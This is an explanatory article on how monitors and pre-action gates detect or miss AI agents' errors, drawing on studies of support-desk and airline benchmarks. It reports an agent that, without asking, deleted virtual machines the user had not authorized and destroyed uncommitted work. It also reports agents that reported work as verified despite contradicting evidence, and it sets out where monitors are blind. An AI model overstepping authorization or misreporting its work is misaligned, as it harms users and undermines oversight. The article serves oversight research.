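# Observable and unobservable errors in the actions of AI agents

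## What makes an agent's error observable

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, a structured request such as "refund 60 dollars on order 1182". Ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which reads it and chooses its next step. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) calls one run on one task an episode, a sequence of actions and observations that ends in a report to the user.

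An action is a tool call, command or edit that changes something outside the agent. The system's state is everything the agent can change, such as the rows of an orders database, the files on a disk or the machines running in a data center. Changes to the state remain after the conversation ends. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which appears on the screen, a wrong refund issued by an agent leaves a customer with the wrong amount of money, and the conversation may not show the error.

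A monitor is anything that reads part of an agent's run, called its view, and decides whether to raise a flag. It may be a few lines of code, a second language model or a person. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests such monitors on a simulated customer-support desk and treats each one as a function that takes a view of the run and returns a verdict. It compares a view that includes every step, with its tool call and result, to a view of the same runs that includes only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

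A monitor can test checkable relationships within its view. A checkable relationship is a condition that links an action to other recorded facts and that a fixed procedure can decide. For example, a monitor can check that a refund does not exceed the price paid by comparing two numbers. A wrong action is an observable error for a given monitor if it breaks at least one relationship that the monitor tests, and an unobservable error if it breaks none. The two classes have no standard names, so these are working terms.

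Whether an action is wrong, as distinct from whether the error is observable, depends on what the user or operator wanted (the specification). Monitors rarely have the whole specification. They check relationships that somebody wrote down to stand in for parts of it, and they miss errors that those relationships don't cover.

### The headphones refund

Suppose a customer has three orders, all recent enough to return: wired headphones for $60, wireless headphones for $140 and a keyboard for $45. She writes to a support agent, "please refund the headphones", meaning the wireless pair. The right action is to refund $140 on the wireless order.

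If the agent refunds 160 dollars on that order, the amount exceeds the recorded price, and a monitor can find the error by comparing two fields. If it refunds headphones that another customer bought, the customer number on the order does not match the one on the conversation. If it refunds the keyboard, the product does not match the request, but a monitor needs both the text of the request and the product category of the order to detect this.

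Now suppose the agent refunds 60 dollars on the wired pair. The amount equals the price, the product is headphones, and the order belongs to the customer, falls within the return period and has not been refunded before. This refund passes every test that the right one would pass. Which refund is right depends only on which pair the customer meant, and nothing in the record shows which one that was.

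Whether an error is observable also depends on what the monitor can see and what it checks. A monitor that sees only the final reply, "I have refunded your headphones", cannot detect that the 160-dollar refund was too large. A monitor that sees the whole orders database but checks only whether the order belongs to the customer also misses the overpayment, even though it has the evidence. Conversely, more evidence can make the refund of the wrong pair observable. If the customer had printed a return label for the wireless order that morning, a monitor could require each refund to match an open return, and the refund of the wired pair would fail that check.

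The choice of tests can strongly affect whether an agent's error is detected. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for tasks in five domains, along with checks to raise an alarm when a program failed. After a change in the environment, those checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four domains. Evidence of failure was available, since a monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of the failures in three domains, but the agents' checks did not examine the recorded relations that revealed them. When told that nothing except its checks would call it back, the strongest agent wrote checks that caught most of the failures.

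*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels a step as an error only if it is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, without hindsight. By that standard, the agent that chose the wired pair erred by not asking the customer first, and it would have made the same error if it had picked the wireless pair by luck. A test could catch this error by rejecting any refund when two orders match the request and the customer has not confirmed one. But the test would reject lucky and unlucky guesses alike, so it could not be used to determine which pair was the right one.

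### Error messages, broken rules, detection and notice

Descriptions of agent failures tend to mix up four questions: whether the action produced an error message, whether it broke a rule, whether a monitor could tell that it was wrong, and whether anyone noticed. The answers often differ for the same action.

An error message usually reports that a call failed to run, so a wrong action can execute without producing one. Such an action is a silent failure. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and receives a success message.

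A service can return a success code even when it processes a request incorrectly. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent one service four versions of a query that differed only in the spelling and format of the filters. With the company-size filter written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All four responses had a success status code.

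Agents are more likely to notice a fault when a tool returns an explicit error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, compared with 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Because the faults were in the tools, these figures measure how often agents suspect a tool's result, not how often they overlook their own bad choices.

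An agent can also break a rule without causing an error message. Mohammadi deliberately made his refund tool permissive. Like a real payments interface, it pays out even if the agent never checked the order's eligibility, and only a separate rule checker flags the violation. If the order does qualify for a full refund, the right customer receives the right amount even though the agent skipped a required step. The wrong headphones are the opposite case, where the result is bad although the agent broke no written rule.

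Whether the agent "broke a rule" there depends on how broadly "rule" is defined. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsafe steps by five constraints: goal, capability, factual, procedural and state. The goal constraint forbids an agent to change the target beyond what the user authorized, which would cover the wrong headphones. The state constraint covers an agent that reports an email as sent after the email tool returned a failure. A monitor can test the email case by comparing the report with the log. To test the goal constraint, it needs a record of what the user authorized, and "the headphones" is too vague to serve well as that record.

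An error is observable if it can be detected, even when nothing signals that it has occurred. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes physics simulations that finish normally and yield plausible data although a misused analysis option has corrupted the data's physical meaning. The output looks normal, but a monitor that can also read the script that produced it could still detect the error. The project's evaluation has a language model check each script against pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the time step is one femtosecond.

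An error can be observable even if nobody notices it. In 68 (72%) of the runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistaken belief or action before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a verifying agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

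An error signal can also exist without ever reaching a person in a usable form. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) counts at least 28 such occasions across 22 incidents in a production system.

### Departures from a reference solution

Researchers need a standard of correctness to count errors, and benchmarks often supply a reference solution, which is the final state or sequence of calls that a correct run should produce. Comparing an agent's changes with the reference is mechanical and takes little effort, but it also flags some correct work as wrong. Suppose the reference for a support task refunds the customer's card, but in one run the customer agrees to store credit, which the shop's policy allows. The database then differs from the reference even though the agent did what the customer wanted.

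Dokme and colleagues faced this problem when they collected errors that agents had made unprompted, to use as starting points for tests of recovery. Ten open-weight models produced 4,568 valid runs on 487 tasks. A program replayed every run, including the successful ones, and flagged each change of state that departed from the reference, such as an incorrect field value or an unwanted record. They treat each flag only as a candidate error, because the action may be a valid alternative. A fixed procedure then selected candidates to balance kinds of error and sizes of model, and each candidate had to restore exactly on replay. An AI scan marked the candidates that looked doubtful as errors, and each of those was reviewed individually to judge whether the action was wrong given the request, the policy and the information available at the time. The process yielded 129 errors.

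The dataset could include valid alternatives mislabeled as errors, because candidates that the scan did not flag as doubtful were added on the mechanical evidence alone. Task success would have been a worse guide. In AppWorld, one of the three environments, 40 of the 84 later attempts that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

The screening program also had a reference solution, a specification written in advance for a task whose right answer the designers knew. A monitor that could see one would immediately catch the refund of the wired headphones, because the reference would list the wireless order. Monitors in live use usually lack a reference solution, and a working support desk would not have one for this refund.

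### Other vocabularies

"Silent" and "loud" are common terms, but their meanings vary between papers. Kraishan calls a tool fault loud if it returns an explicit error and quiet if it returns a well-formed wrong value. *Fail Loudly* (2026), which covers agents that analyze data, uses "silent" for plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit sign of failure, such as a tidy 25-row table whose rows an agent has matched wrongly. Mohammadi distinguishes silent from loud by whether the run still ends in the refund amount or escalation that the case requires. A refund of an unauthorized amount is therefore loud in his sense, even though his permissive tool pays it without an error message.

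*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) classifies criteria rather than individual errors. A criterion is decidable if a fixed procedure can return the exact answer from stated facts without interpretation; otherwise it requires judgment. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgment. One duty can contain both kinds. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, the deadline can be checked by comparing two timestamps, but whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment. The distinction does not depend on difficulty, since a decidable criterion can be tedious to check and a judgment can be obvious to any reader. A decidable criterion does not by itself make an error observable, because a monitor without the timestamps cannot check whether the firm met the deadline.

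Some errors can be detected because they conflict with the recorded facts, while others can be detected only by comparing the work with the specification. These have no settled names, but could be called "self-revealing" and "specification-relative" errors. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) gives an example, though it uses neither term. Among 243 factory models that agents had built, 30 contained silent errors. A gate that required each model to build and run caught none of them. Eight checks on the models' behavior, such as whether items vanished or multiplied, flagged 16. That count may overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers wrote them knowing how the models had failed. The checks missed misreadings of the specification, which produced internally consistent models that answered a different question from the one posed.

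| Terms | Used by | Dividing question | Refund of the wired pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud / quiet | Kraishan, for tool faults | Does the tool return an explicit error? | Quiet, if the term extends to agents' choices |
| Loud / silent | Mohammadi | Does the run end in the required refund amount or escalation? | Loud: 60 dollars went out, not 140 |
| Self-revealing / specification-relative | Descriptive labels | Do recorded facts expose the error without the specification? | Specification-relative |
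| Decidable / judgment | Rhodes, for criteria | Can a fixed procedure over stated facts settle the criterion? | Judgment: which pair did she mean? |
| Observable / unobservable | Working terms | Does the action break a relationship that this monitor tests within its view? | Unobservable from the orders and the request |

### The wrong virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes a real case of a substituted target, summarized by the company's monitor of internal use. A user authorized the deletion of remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find those names in one namespace and substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, which are working copies of a code repository. Later it acknowledged that the cleanup may have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, and it stopped after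 the user objected.

A monitor that reads only the commands has little evidence that cleaning up machine 5 is an error. The machine exists, and the agent's credentials evidently allowed the cleanup, since it ran, but the same would be true of an authorized cleanup of machine 1. A monitor that also has the list of named machines can catch the error before anything runs by checking whether the target is machine 1, 2 or 3. A ban on cleaning up machines with active processes might have stopped the same commands, but it would also stop the cleanup of machine 1 if somebody had left a job running there. Active processes indicate a risk, but they don't show that the machine is the wrong one. If the user had written "the three old test machines" and nothing on record showed which ones they were, the monitor would have no list to check, as in the headphones example.

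OpenAI's monitor evidently had access to the request, because its summary lists the machines the user had authorized. However, the cleanup ended because the user objected.

A monitor can detect some destructive commands without knowing what the user asked for. The Decoder, a news site, reported that in a handful of cases GPT-5.6, running with full access and no sandbox, accidentally deleted the user's entire home directory. A monitor can catch this error by comparing the folder a command is about to delete with the location of the home directory.

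Fayyazi and colleagues, motivated partly by the virtual-machine case, built two versions of each test task. The versions differ in a single fact, such as a policy line, an owner's message or a ticket's status, which makes the same action authorized in one and unauthorized in the other. Until that fact appears in the run, the versions look identical, so no monitor can do better than chance at telling them apart.

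## Why a monitor cannot detect what its input does not show

The matched tasks of Fayyazi and colleagues illustrate a limit on every monitor. A monitor computes its verdict from its view, so it must treat two runs with the same view alike, even if only one contains an error.

To state this exactly, let V(r) be the view that a run r gives the monitor, and let the monitor be a function M that returns 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Model judges often sample their output at random, so M also takes a random seed s, drawn independently of the run. The verdict on r is then M(V(r), s). Now take a faulty run f and its clean twin c, a correct run that matches f except for the fault and its direct effects. If V(f) = V(c), then M(V(f), s) = M(V(c), s) for every seed s. The verdicts on f and c therefore have the same distribution, and

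P(M flags f) − P(M flags c) = 0.

The difference stays zero when we average over any number of such pairs, so the flag rate on the faults equals the flag rate on their twins. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves more generally that anything an evaluator computes from what it perceives is the same for all inputs it cannot tell apart. Mahran counts a random seed as part of the input, so the result also covers judges that sample.

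A judge that samples may flag the faulty run and pass its twin on one occasion, since it draws a new seed each time, but over many draws it flags both at the same rate. A stronger model, a longer prompt or a vote among several judges changes the monitor M but not its view V, so none of them helps tell the runs in these pairs apart. Letting the monitor query the orders database does change V, so the argument must be repeated for the larger view.

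In the headphones example, two customers with identical orders could send identical messages, one meaning the wireless pair and the other the wired pair. If the agent refunds both customers for the wired pair, only the first customer's refund is wrong, but the two records match in every field. A monitor that flags a random 30% of the refunds where two orders fit the request has a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Any change that raises its recall on these refunds raises its false-alarm rate by the same amount.

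In this twin, the agent takes the same action as in the faulty run, but the customer meant something different. Fayyazi and colleagues build their pairs this way. Mohammadi instead keeps the task fixed and corrects the action. In the headphones example, that twin would refund the wireless pair, so the order number and amount would be different. A monitor can see this difference but still cannot tell which refund the customer wanted.

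### Before the decisive fact appears

The limit can also depend on time, because a monitor sees more as a run proceeds. CAPE-Bench, a set of matched tasks by Fayyazi and colleagues, has 24 templates, each with two versions that share the same tools and random seed. In one template, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and the agent can look up a development cluster. In the unauthorized version, the lookup returns the decisive fact that another team has reserved the cluster and nobody may stop it.

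The proof goes step by step through the run. Both versions start with the same context. Suppose the contexts still match at some step before the decisive fact appears. The agent then takes the same action in both versions, because the model, context and seed are the same. The tool returns the same result, because the decisive fact is by definition the first result that differs. The contexts therefore still match after that step. Until the decisive fact appears, a monitor that reads the context gets the same input in both versions. So does a monitor that reads the agent's internal activations, because these depend only on the tokens and the model's weights.

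Fayyazi and colleagues express the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots a monitor's recall against its false-alarm rate across all thresholds for raising a flag. The area under it equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct run, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. If two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two correct runs score 0.7 and 0.2, the faulty run has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

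When faulty and correct runs have the same distribution of scores, a faulty run outscores a correct one as often as the reverse, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. Fayyazi and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51 for violations that agents committed before they had seen the decisive fact, and between 0.77 and 0.95 for violations committed afterwards.

If an agent stops the cluster without first doing a lookup, a monitor that reads only the agent's record cannot determine whether the stop was allowed. A gate could reject every stop made without a lookup, but it would then also reject those that were authorized. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a gate needs a second channel for fetching the fact before it lets the action run.

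### Inferring actions that the monitor did not see

A monitor can sometimes infer an event it did not observe. Researchers on multi-agent systems studied this problem before language-model agents existed. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) considers a monitor that enforces obligations and prohibitions but sees only some of the agents' actions.

In one example, three robots move among six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A and robot 3 in office E. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 leaving A. During the same step, robot 3 enters A through a corridor without a camera, which breaks the rule because robot 1 occupied A when the step began. A monitor that tests only the recorded moves misses this violation.

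One step later, a camera records robot 3 leaving A. The monitor can infer that robot 3 moved from E to A in the first step, because robot 3 began in E and each robot makes one move per step. No permitted sequence of moves fits what the cameras recorded. Robot 2 made the same forbidden move into A, but it never passed a camera. Whether the monitor can infer robot 2's violation depends on which other offices robot 2 could have reached.

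In tests, reconstructing unseen actions significantly increased the number of violations the monitor detected. Criado and Such also distinguish violations where the monitor can identify the forbidden action from those where it can determine only that an agent broke some rule.

Inference of this kind is consistent with the limit. A monitor can infer an error with certainty only if every run that fits its input contains one. Otherwise, it can at best estimate how likely an error is. It can only estimate this for the refund of the wired headphones, because its input also fits a correct run in which the customer meant the wired pair.

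### Errors that land inside the permitted set

Checks on an agent's actions work much like error-detecting codes in telecommunications. The simplest such code adds one bit to each message so that the number of ones is even, and the receiver rejects any string with an odd number of ones. The receiver therefore catches the error if noise flips one bit, but if noise flips two, the count stays even and the corrupted message passes. Because the receiver has no original message to compare, it can test only whether the code permits the string, so it accepts any error that turns one permitted string into another.

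Designers of codes choose the permitted strings so that likely errors produce strings outside the set. Hamming's seven-bit code permits 16 of the 128 possible strings, and any two of the 16 differ in at least three places. The receiver therefore always rejects a string with one or two flipped bits, although three flips can produce another permitted string. Nobody chooses a shop's orders to differ from one another in this way. Refunds for the wired and wireless headphones are both permitted, and a small misunderstanding can lead to one instead of the other.

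Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders and its only check is that the refunded order belongs to the customer. She has three orders, and one of them is the right one to refund. Of the 9,999 wrong orders, the check rejects 9,997 and passes the other two that are hers. It rejects 99.98% of the wrong orders, but its recall depends on which of them the agent actually picks:

recall = the sum of p(o) over all wrong orders o that the check rejects,

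where p(o) is the share of the agent's wrong picks that fall on order o. If the agent's mistakes were spread evenly over the database, recall would also be 99.98%. But an agent that has just looked up a customer's orders seems much likelier to confuse two of them than to pick a stranger's. If 90% of its wrong picks fall on her two other orders, the check catches only 10%.

Suppose further that those 90% consist of 80% on the wired headphones and 10% on the keyboard. A second check, that the product must be headphones, would also reject the keyboard. It would rule out only one more of the 9,999 orders but raise recall from 10% to 20%. These shares are invented, and a real shop would have to measure its own. The example shows why the number of possible wrong actions a check blocks, however large, is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch.

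In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) designed faults to stay inside a permitted set. Each of their simulated workflows has to update one particular ticket, document or order. The injected fault selects a different record that is equally valid in the registry, and later steps look it up and update it without raising an error. Only a verifier at the end detects the mistake, by comparing the result to the expected value the researchers supplied.

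If the log includes the verifier's result, a model can tell that the run failed but may not be able to tell which step caused the failure. Zhu and Pu made 108 pairs of faulty runs, where both runs in a pair ended in the same failure but went wrong at different steps. Once they blanked out the agent's selections, the two logs in each pair were identical byte for byte. Any answer could then be right for at most one run in the pair, so average accuracy could not exceed 50%. All five models they tested scored zero on these logs, but found the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of runs when given complete logs.

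When logs contained only the fields that common logging standards carry, the models again detected failures almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of at least 99.5%, but they named the right step in at most 0.5% of runs. The same input can therefore be enough for a monitor to answer one question about a run but not another.

Models do not reliably detect when their input is insufficient. Zhu and Pu gave five models ambiguous logs and told them to name a cause only if the evidence supported a single one. The instruction reduced unsupported answers in three models, but the other two still named a cause every time.

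### Recall without detection

A judge may flag a faulty run even when its input does not show the fault, so its recall can be mistaken for detection. Mohammadi measured this effect on his simulated support desk. A fixed script handles each request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, confirms eligibility, refunds the authorized amount or escalates the case, and replies. A second program makes one edit to a correct run and replays it, so that the tools return the results that follow from the edit. Each faulty run therefore has a known fault and a matching correct run, without any human labeling. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 correct runs and 50 for each of six types of fault.

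Five judges assessed all 400 runs. The first was a program with eight rules. The second and third both used Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One of these, the reply-only judge, read the request and the final reply and was asked to assess the reply. The other, the step-checking judge, read the full run and was asked to check each step. The fourth judge used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for the same step-checking task. The fifth took a majority vote over three samples from the Qwen2.5 step-checking judge.

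For each judge, Mohammadi computed paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of their clean twins it flags. A judge that flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of the twins has a recall of 76% and a paired discrimination of zero. The table gives recall for three of the judges, with paired discrimination in percentage points in parentheses. The paired figures cover the 251 faults whose twins were among the 100 correct runs.

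| Fault | Reply changes? | Eight rules | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again in place of the policy | No | 0% (0) | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 100% (+100) | 34% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% (+100) | 74% (0) | 100% (+100) |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 100% (+100) | 76% (0) | 100% (+100) |
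| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% (+100) | 100% (+66) | 96% (+96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% (0) | 50% (+16) | 18% (+18) |
| *Correct runs flagged* | | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Four types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that sees only the reply receives the same input for the faulty version as for its clean twin. In all 151 such pairs, it returned the same verdict, stated confidence and written rationale for both versions. Its recall of 34% to 76% on these faults is therefore just the rate at which it flags correct replies.

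That rate varies with the kind of request. Among correct runs, the judge flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 requests about orders already refunded, and none of the 50 other escalations. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only where a refund is due, and in those cases the judge flags most correct replies too. The two faults with 34% recall occur in every kind of case, including those where the judge flags nothing. The judge can detect neither wrong amounts nor invented product codes, though a reader who saw only the recall figures might conclude that it is good at detecting the first and bad at detecting the second.

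The problem remains when faults are sorted by their consequences. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the more serious faults, which led to a wrong refund amount or a missing escalation, and 45% of the rest. But 55 of its 105 flags on the more serious faults were on runs whose replies were identical to their twins'. Paired discrimination was 39 points for the more serious faults and 5 points for the rest.

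The smaller model is an extreme example of how recall can mislead. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one, so its recall was 99% but its paired discrimination was about −1 point.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. That is too few correct runs to show that false alarms are rare, since the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty and the judge flagged 3.6% of the correct ones, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

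The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they were shown, so Mohammadi later ran all four combinations. When the model was shown only the reply, telling it to check each step did not help. Paired discrimination on these faults stayed at zero, except for one verdict in 200 pairs that differed because of random variation in the software. When the model was shown every step, it scored 100 points if told to check each step and 69 if told to judge only the reply. With the reply-only instruction, it caught every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount but only 6 of the 50 redundant order lookups. Detecting any of these faults required showing the model every step, and detecting some of them also required telling it to check each step.

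These reruns used a newer version of the software that serves the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the same four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero. The largest drop in recall for any one type was 54 points, even though the model and its input had not changed.

A monitor can also miss an error that its input does show. Both judges could read the invented promises in the reply, and the step-checking judge could compare them to every tool result. One reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The step-checking judge found that the steps followed the procedure and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Of the four invented sentences, it flagged the one about an apology voucher in all 8 cases, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. Voting did not help because the samples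 mostly missed the same promises. All three samples missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed.

Both models are small enough to run on a single workstation, and a stronger one might well check the reply against the steps. But no model given only the request and the reply could do better than zero on the unchanged replies. The experiment doesn't show how often real errors leave the reply unchanged, because Mohammadi's program set that share when it injected the faults. In 75 of the faulty runs, the reply states the authorized amount although the agent refunded the full price. When Qwen2.5 ran the desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded, so a wrong amount would probably have been visible in them.

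The results from those agent-run cases are less favorable to step checking. The rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. In the later reruns, the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, while the step-checking judge flagged only 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the rules cannot detect redundant lookups or invented promises.

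### Predicting where errors are likelier

A monitor that cannot tell a faulty run from a correct one that looks the same may still learn that some kinds of task go wrong more often than others. Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds to customers with two orders that fit the request, and 50 of the refunds are wrong. It issues another 100 to customers with only one such order, and 10 of those refunds are wrong. If the monitor gives every refund in the first group a score of 1 and every refund in the second a score of 0, its AUROC over all 200 refunds is 0.74. Within each group, the AUROC is 0.5 because every refund gets the same score.

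Fayyazi and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each combination of model and task template and then average the results, because a monitor could otherwise score well just by recognizing templates in which agents often break the rules.

Such a prediction can still be useful. A person with time to review only 100 of the 200 refunds should review the first group, which contains 50 of the 60 errors. But to find out which 50 refunds were errors, the reviewer will need information the monitor did not have, such as an answer from the customer.

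The same is true of a prediction based on what customers usually mean. Suppose nine in ten customers who own both pairs and write "the headphones" mean the newer pair, and the agent picks between the pairs at random. Then 90% of its refunds on the older pair are wrong. A monitor that flags every refund on the older pair will be right 90% of the time, but it will also flag the 10% that are correct, because their records look the same as the others.

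## Rule checks on a proposed action

A monitor that reads finished runs can report a wrong refund but cannot stop it. A gate can, because it tests each action before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the proposed call and the current state of the database:

g(tool name, arguments, state) → allow or reject.

Suppose the support agent proposes a refund of 160 dollars on the wireless headphones. The software that runs the agent intercepts the call before it reaches the refund tool and passes the gate the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The gate looks up the order, finds a price of 140 dollars and applies a fixed rule that the amount must not exceed the price. The proposed refund breaks the rule, so the refund tool never runs. The agent instead receives a reason for the refusal, such as "amount exceeds the price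 paid", and can then propose a different call. The gate would have let a refund of 140 dollars through unchanged.

This kind of gate doesn't call a language model or write to the database, and it always returns the same verdict for the same call and state. If several gates apply, Reddy and colleagues run them in order and return the reason from the first one that rejects the call.

A gate must take its facts from a source the agent cannot write to. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) fills its gate's record only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot get a payment through by claiming that the user approved it. Each approval also covers only one attempt, so if an approved change fails, the agent must ask the user again before retrying.

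Designers also have to decide what happens when a fact is missing or the gate's code crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if a gate crashes, so that a bug cannot block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) rejects the call if a rule cannot be evaluated, so that missing evidence never counts as permission. When a crashed gate lets calls through, it looks the same from the outside as a working gate that has found nothing to reject.

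### Format, permission and policy

Gates can run several kinds of check, and each needs different evidence. A format check tests whether the call matches the tool's published interface, for example whether the tool exists and whether the amount is a number. It needs only the call and the interface. A permission check tests whether this agent may do this to this record on behalf of this customer, so it also needs the customer's identity and the order's owner. A domain policy check tests whether the action follows the shop's own rules, such as the return period, and needs the current contents of the database.

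A refund of "sixty" dollars fails the format check if the tool expects a number. A refund on a stranger's order has the right format but fails the permission check. The 160-dollar refund passes both but fails the policy check. The refund of the wired headphones passes all three checks.

Much of the research on gates uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks introduced in *τ²-Bench* by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025). The agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools that read or change a database, and must follow a written policy. The airline part has 50 tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the right response in many of the benchmark's tasks is to refuse. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything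 necessary.

The airline tools accept many calls that the policy forbids. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out two warnings in the policy document that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules. An agent whose cancellation breaks these rules still gets the usual success message.

Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,702 calls that their gate stopped on τ²-bench by type of failure, counting a call more than once if it failed in several ways. Format errors accounted for 551, nearly all from telecom agents that called tools reserved for the customer's own phone. Permission failures accounted for 572, most of them changes the customer had not confirmed or actions on something the customer did not own. In 313 calls, the agent tried to do something the policy prohibits outright, such as canceling a non-refundable ticket, and in 411 it acted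 before completing a required step.

How much of a policy a gate can test depends on the information it can access. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67%) depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A gate that reads only the proposed call cannot test any of those 29, but a gate with access to the database can test some of them, including whether a booking qualifies for cancellation.

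### Four gates at an airline desk

Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of gates by running the same agent with and without them. gpt-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database ended in the wrong state although no tool had returned an error.

They then attached four gates, written by hand from the airline's policy, and success rose by 12.4 points to 105 of 250 runs (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4.0 to 21.2 points. Because chance could have affected a result based on five runs per task, they repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain.

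An audit compared every rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution to see which gates were responsible. A rejection counts as correct if the reference solution also avoids the change the call would have made. A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate, for basic-economy tickets, that had been left out of the main test.

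| Gate | What it rejects | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flown flights rule out | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Baggage changes with the wrong price, or that remove bags against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Basic economy (fifth candidate) | Changes to basic-economy flights | 18 | 15 (83%) |
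| Passenger count | Any change in the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, the only one of the five whose removal lowered success. Removing any of the others raised it. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it was written from the same policy document. The passenger-count gate made no mistakes but fired only nine times. Precision alone therefore does not show how much a gate contributes. It also does not measure recall, since a gate can be right every time it fires and still miss most errors.

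The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

In one task, the customer lies to the agent to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1 handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them. The cancellation gate reads the booking in the database, so the lie doesn't affect it. In another task, the agent failed all five runs because it kept proposing changes that the gates rejected and never found a permitted way to finish. A gate guarantees that a particular forbidden action won't happen, but the agent still has to work out what to do instead.

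Most of the silent failures evidently remained. The agent without gates failed 176 runs, about 137 (78%) of them silently. Adding the gates produced a net gain of 31 successful runs, less than a quarter of 137. In some of the remaining failures, a gate would have stopped the wrong action, but the agent then got stuck. Others may have involved actions that broke no rule the gates tested.

Reddy and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. They tested the gates on tasks they had already seen when they chose the rules, and the new seeds do not fix that. The agent also learns from each rejection message which rule it broke, so part of the gain may come from that hint rather than from the block.

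### What the study says about newer agents

gpt-4o-mini is old and weak by current standards, so its failure rate doesn't show how often agents fail today. Reddy and colleagues also tried the four gates on gpt-5.2, where success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, so this model also attempted forbidden changes. But the researchers ran each task only five times and did not repeat the experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 percentage points. The study is better evidence of how gates work than of how much a current agent needs them.

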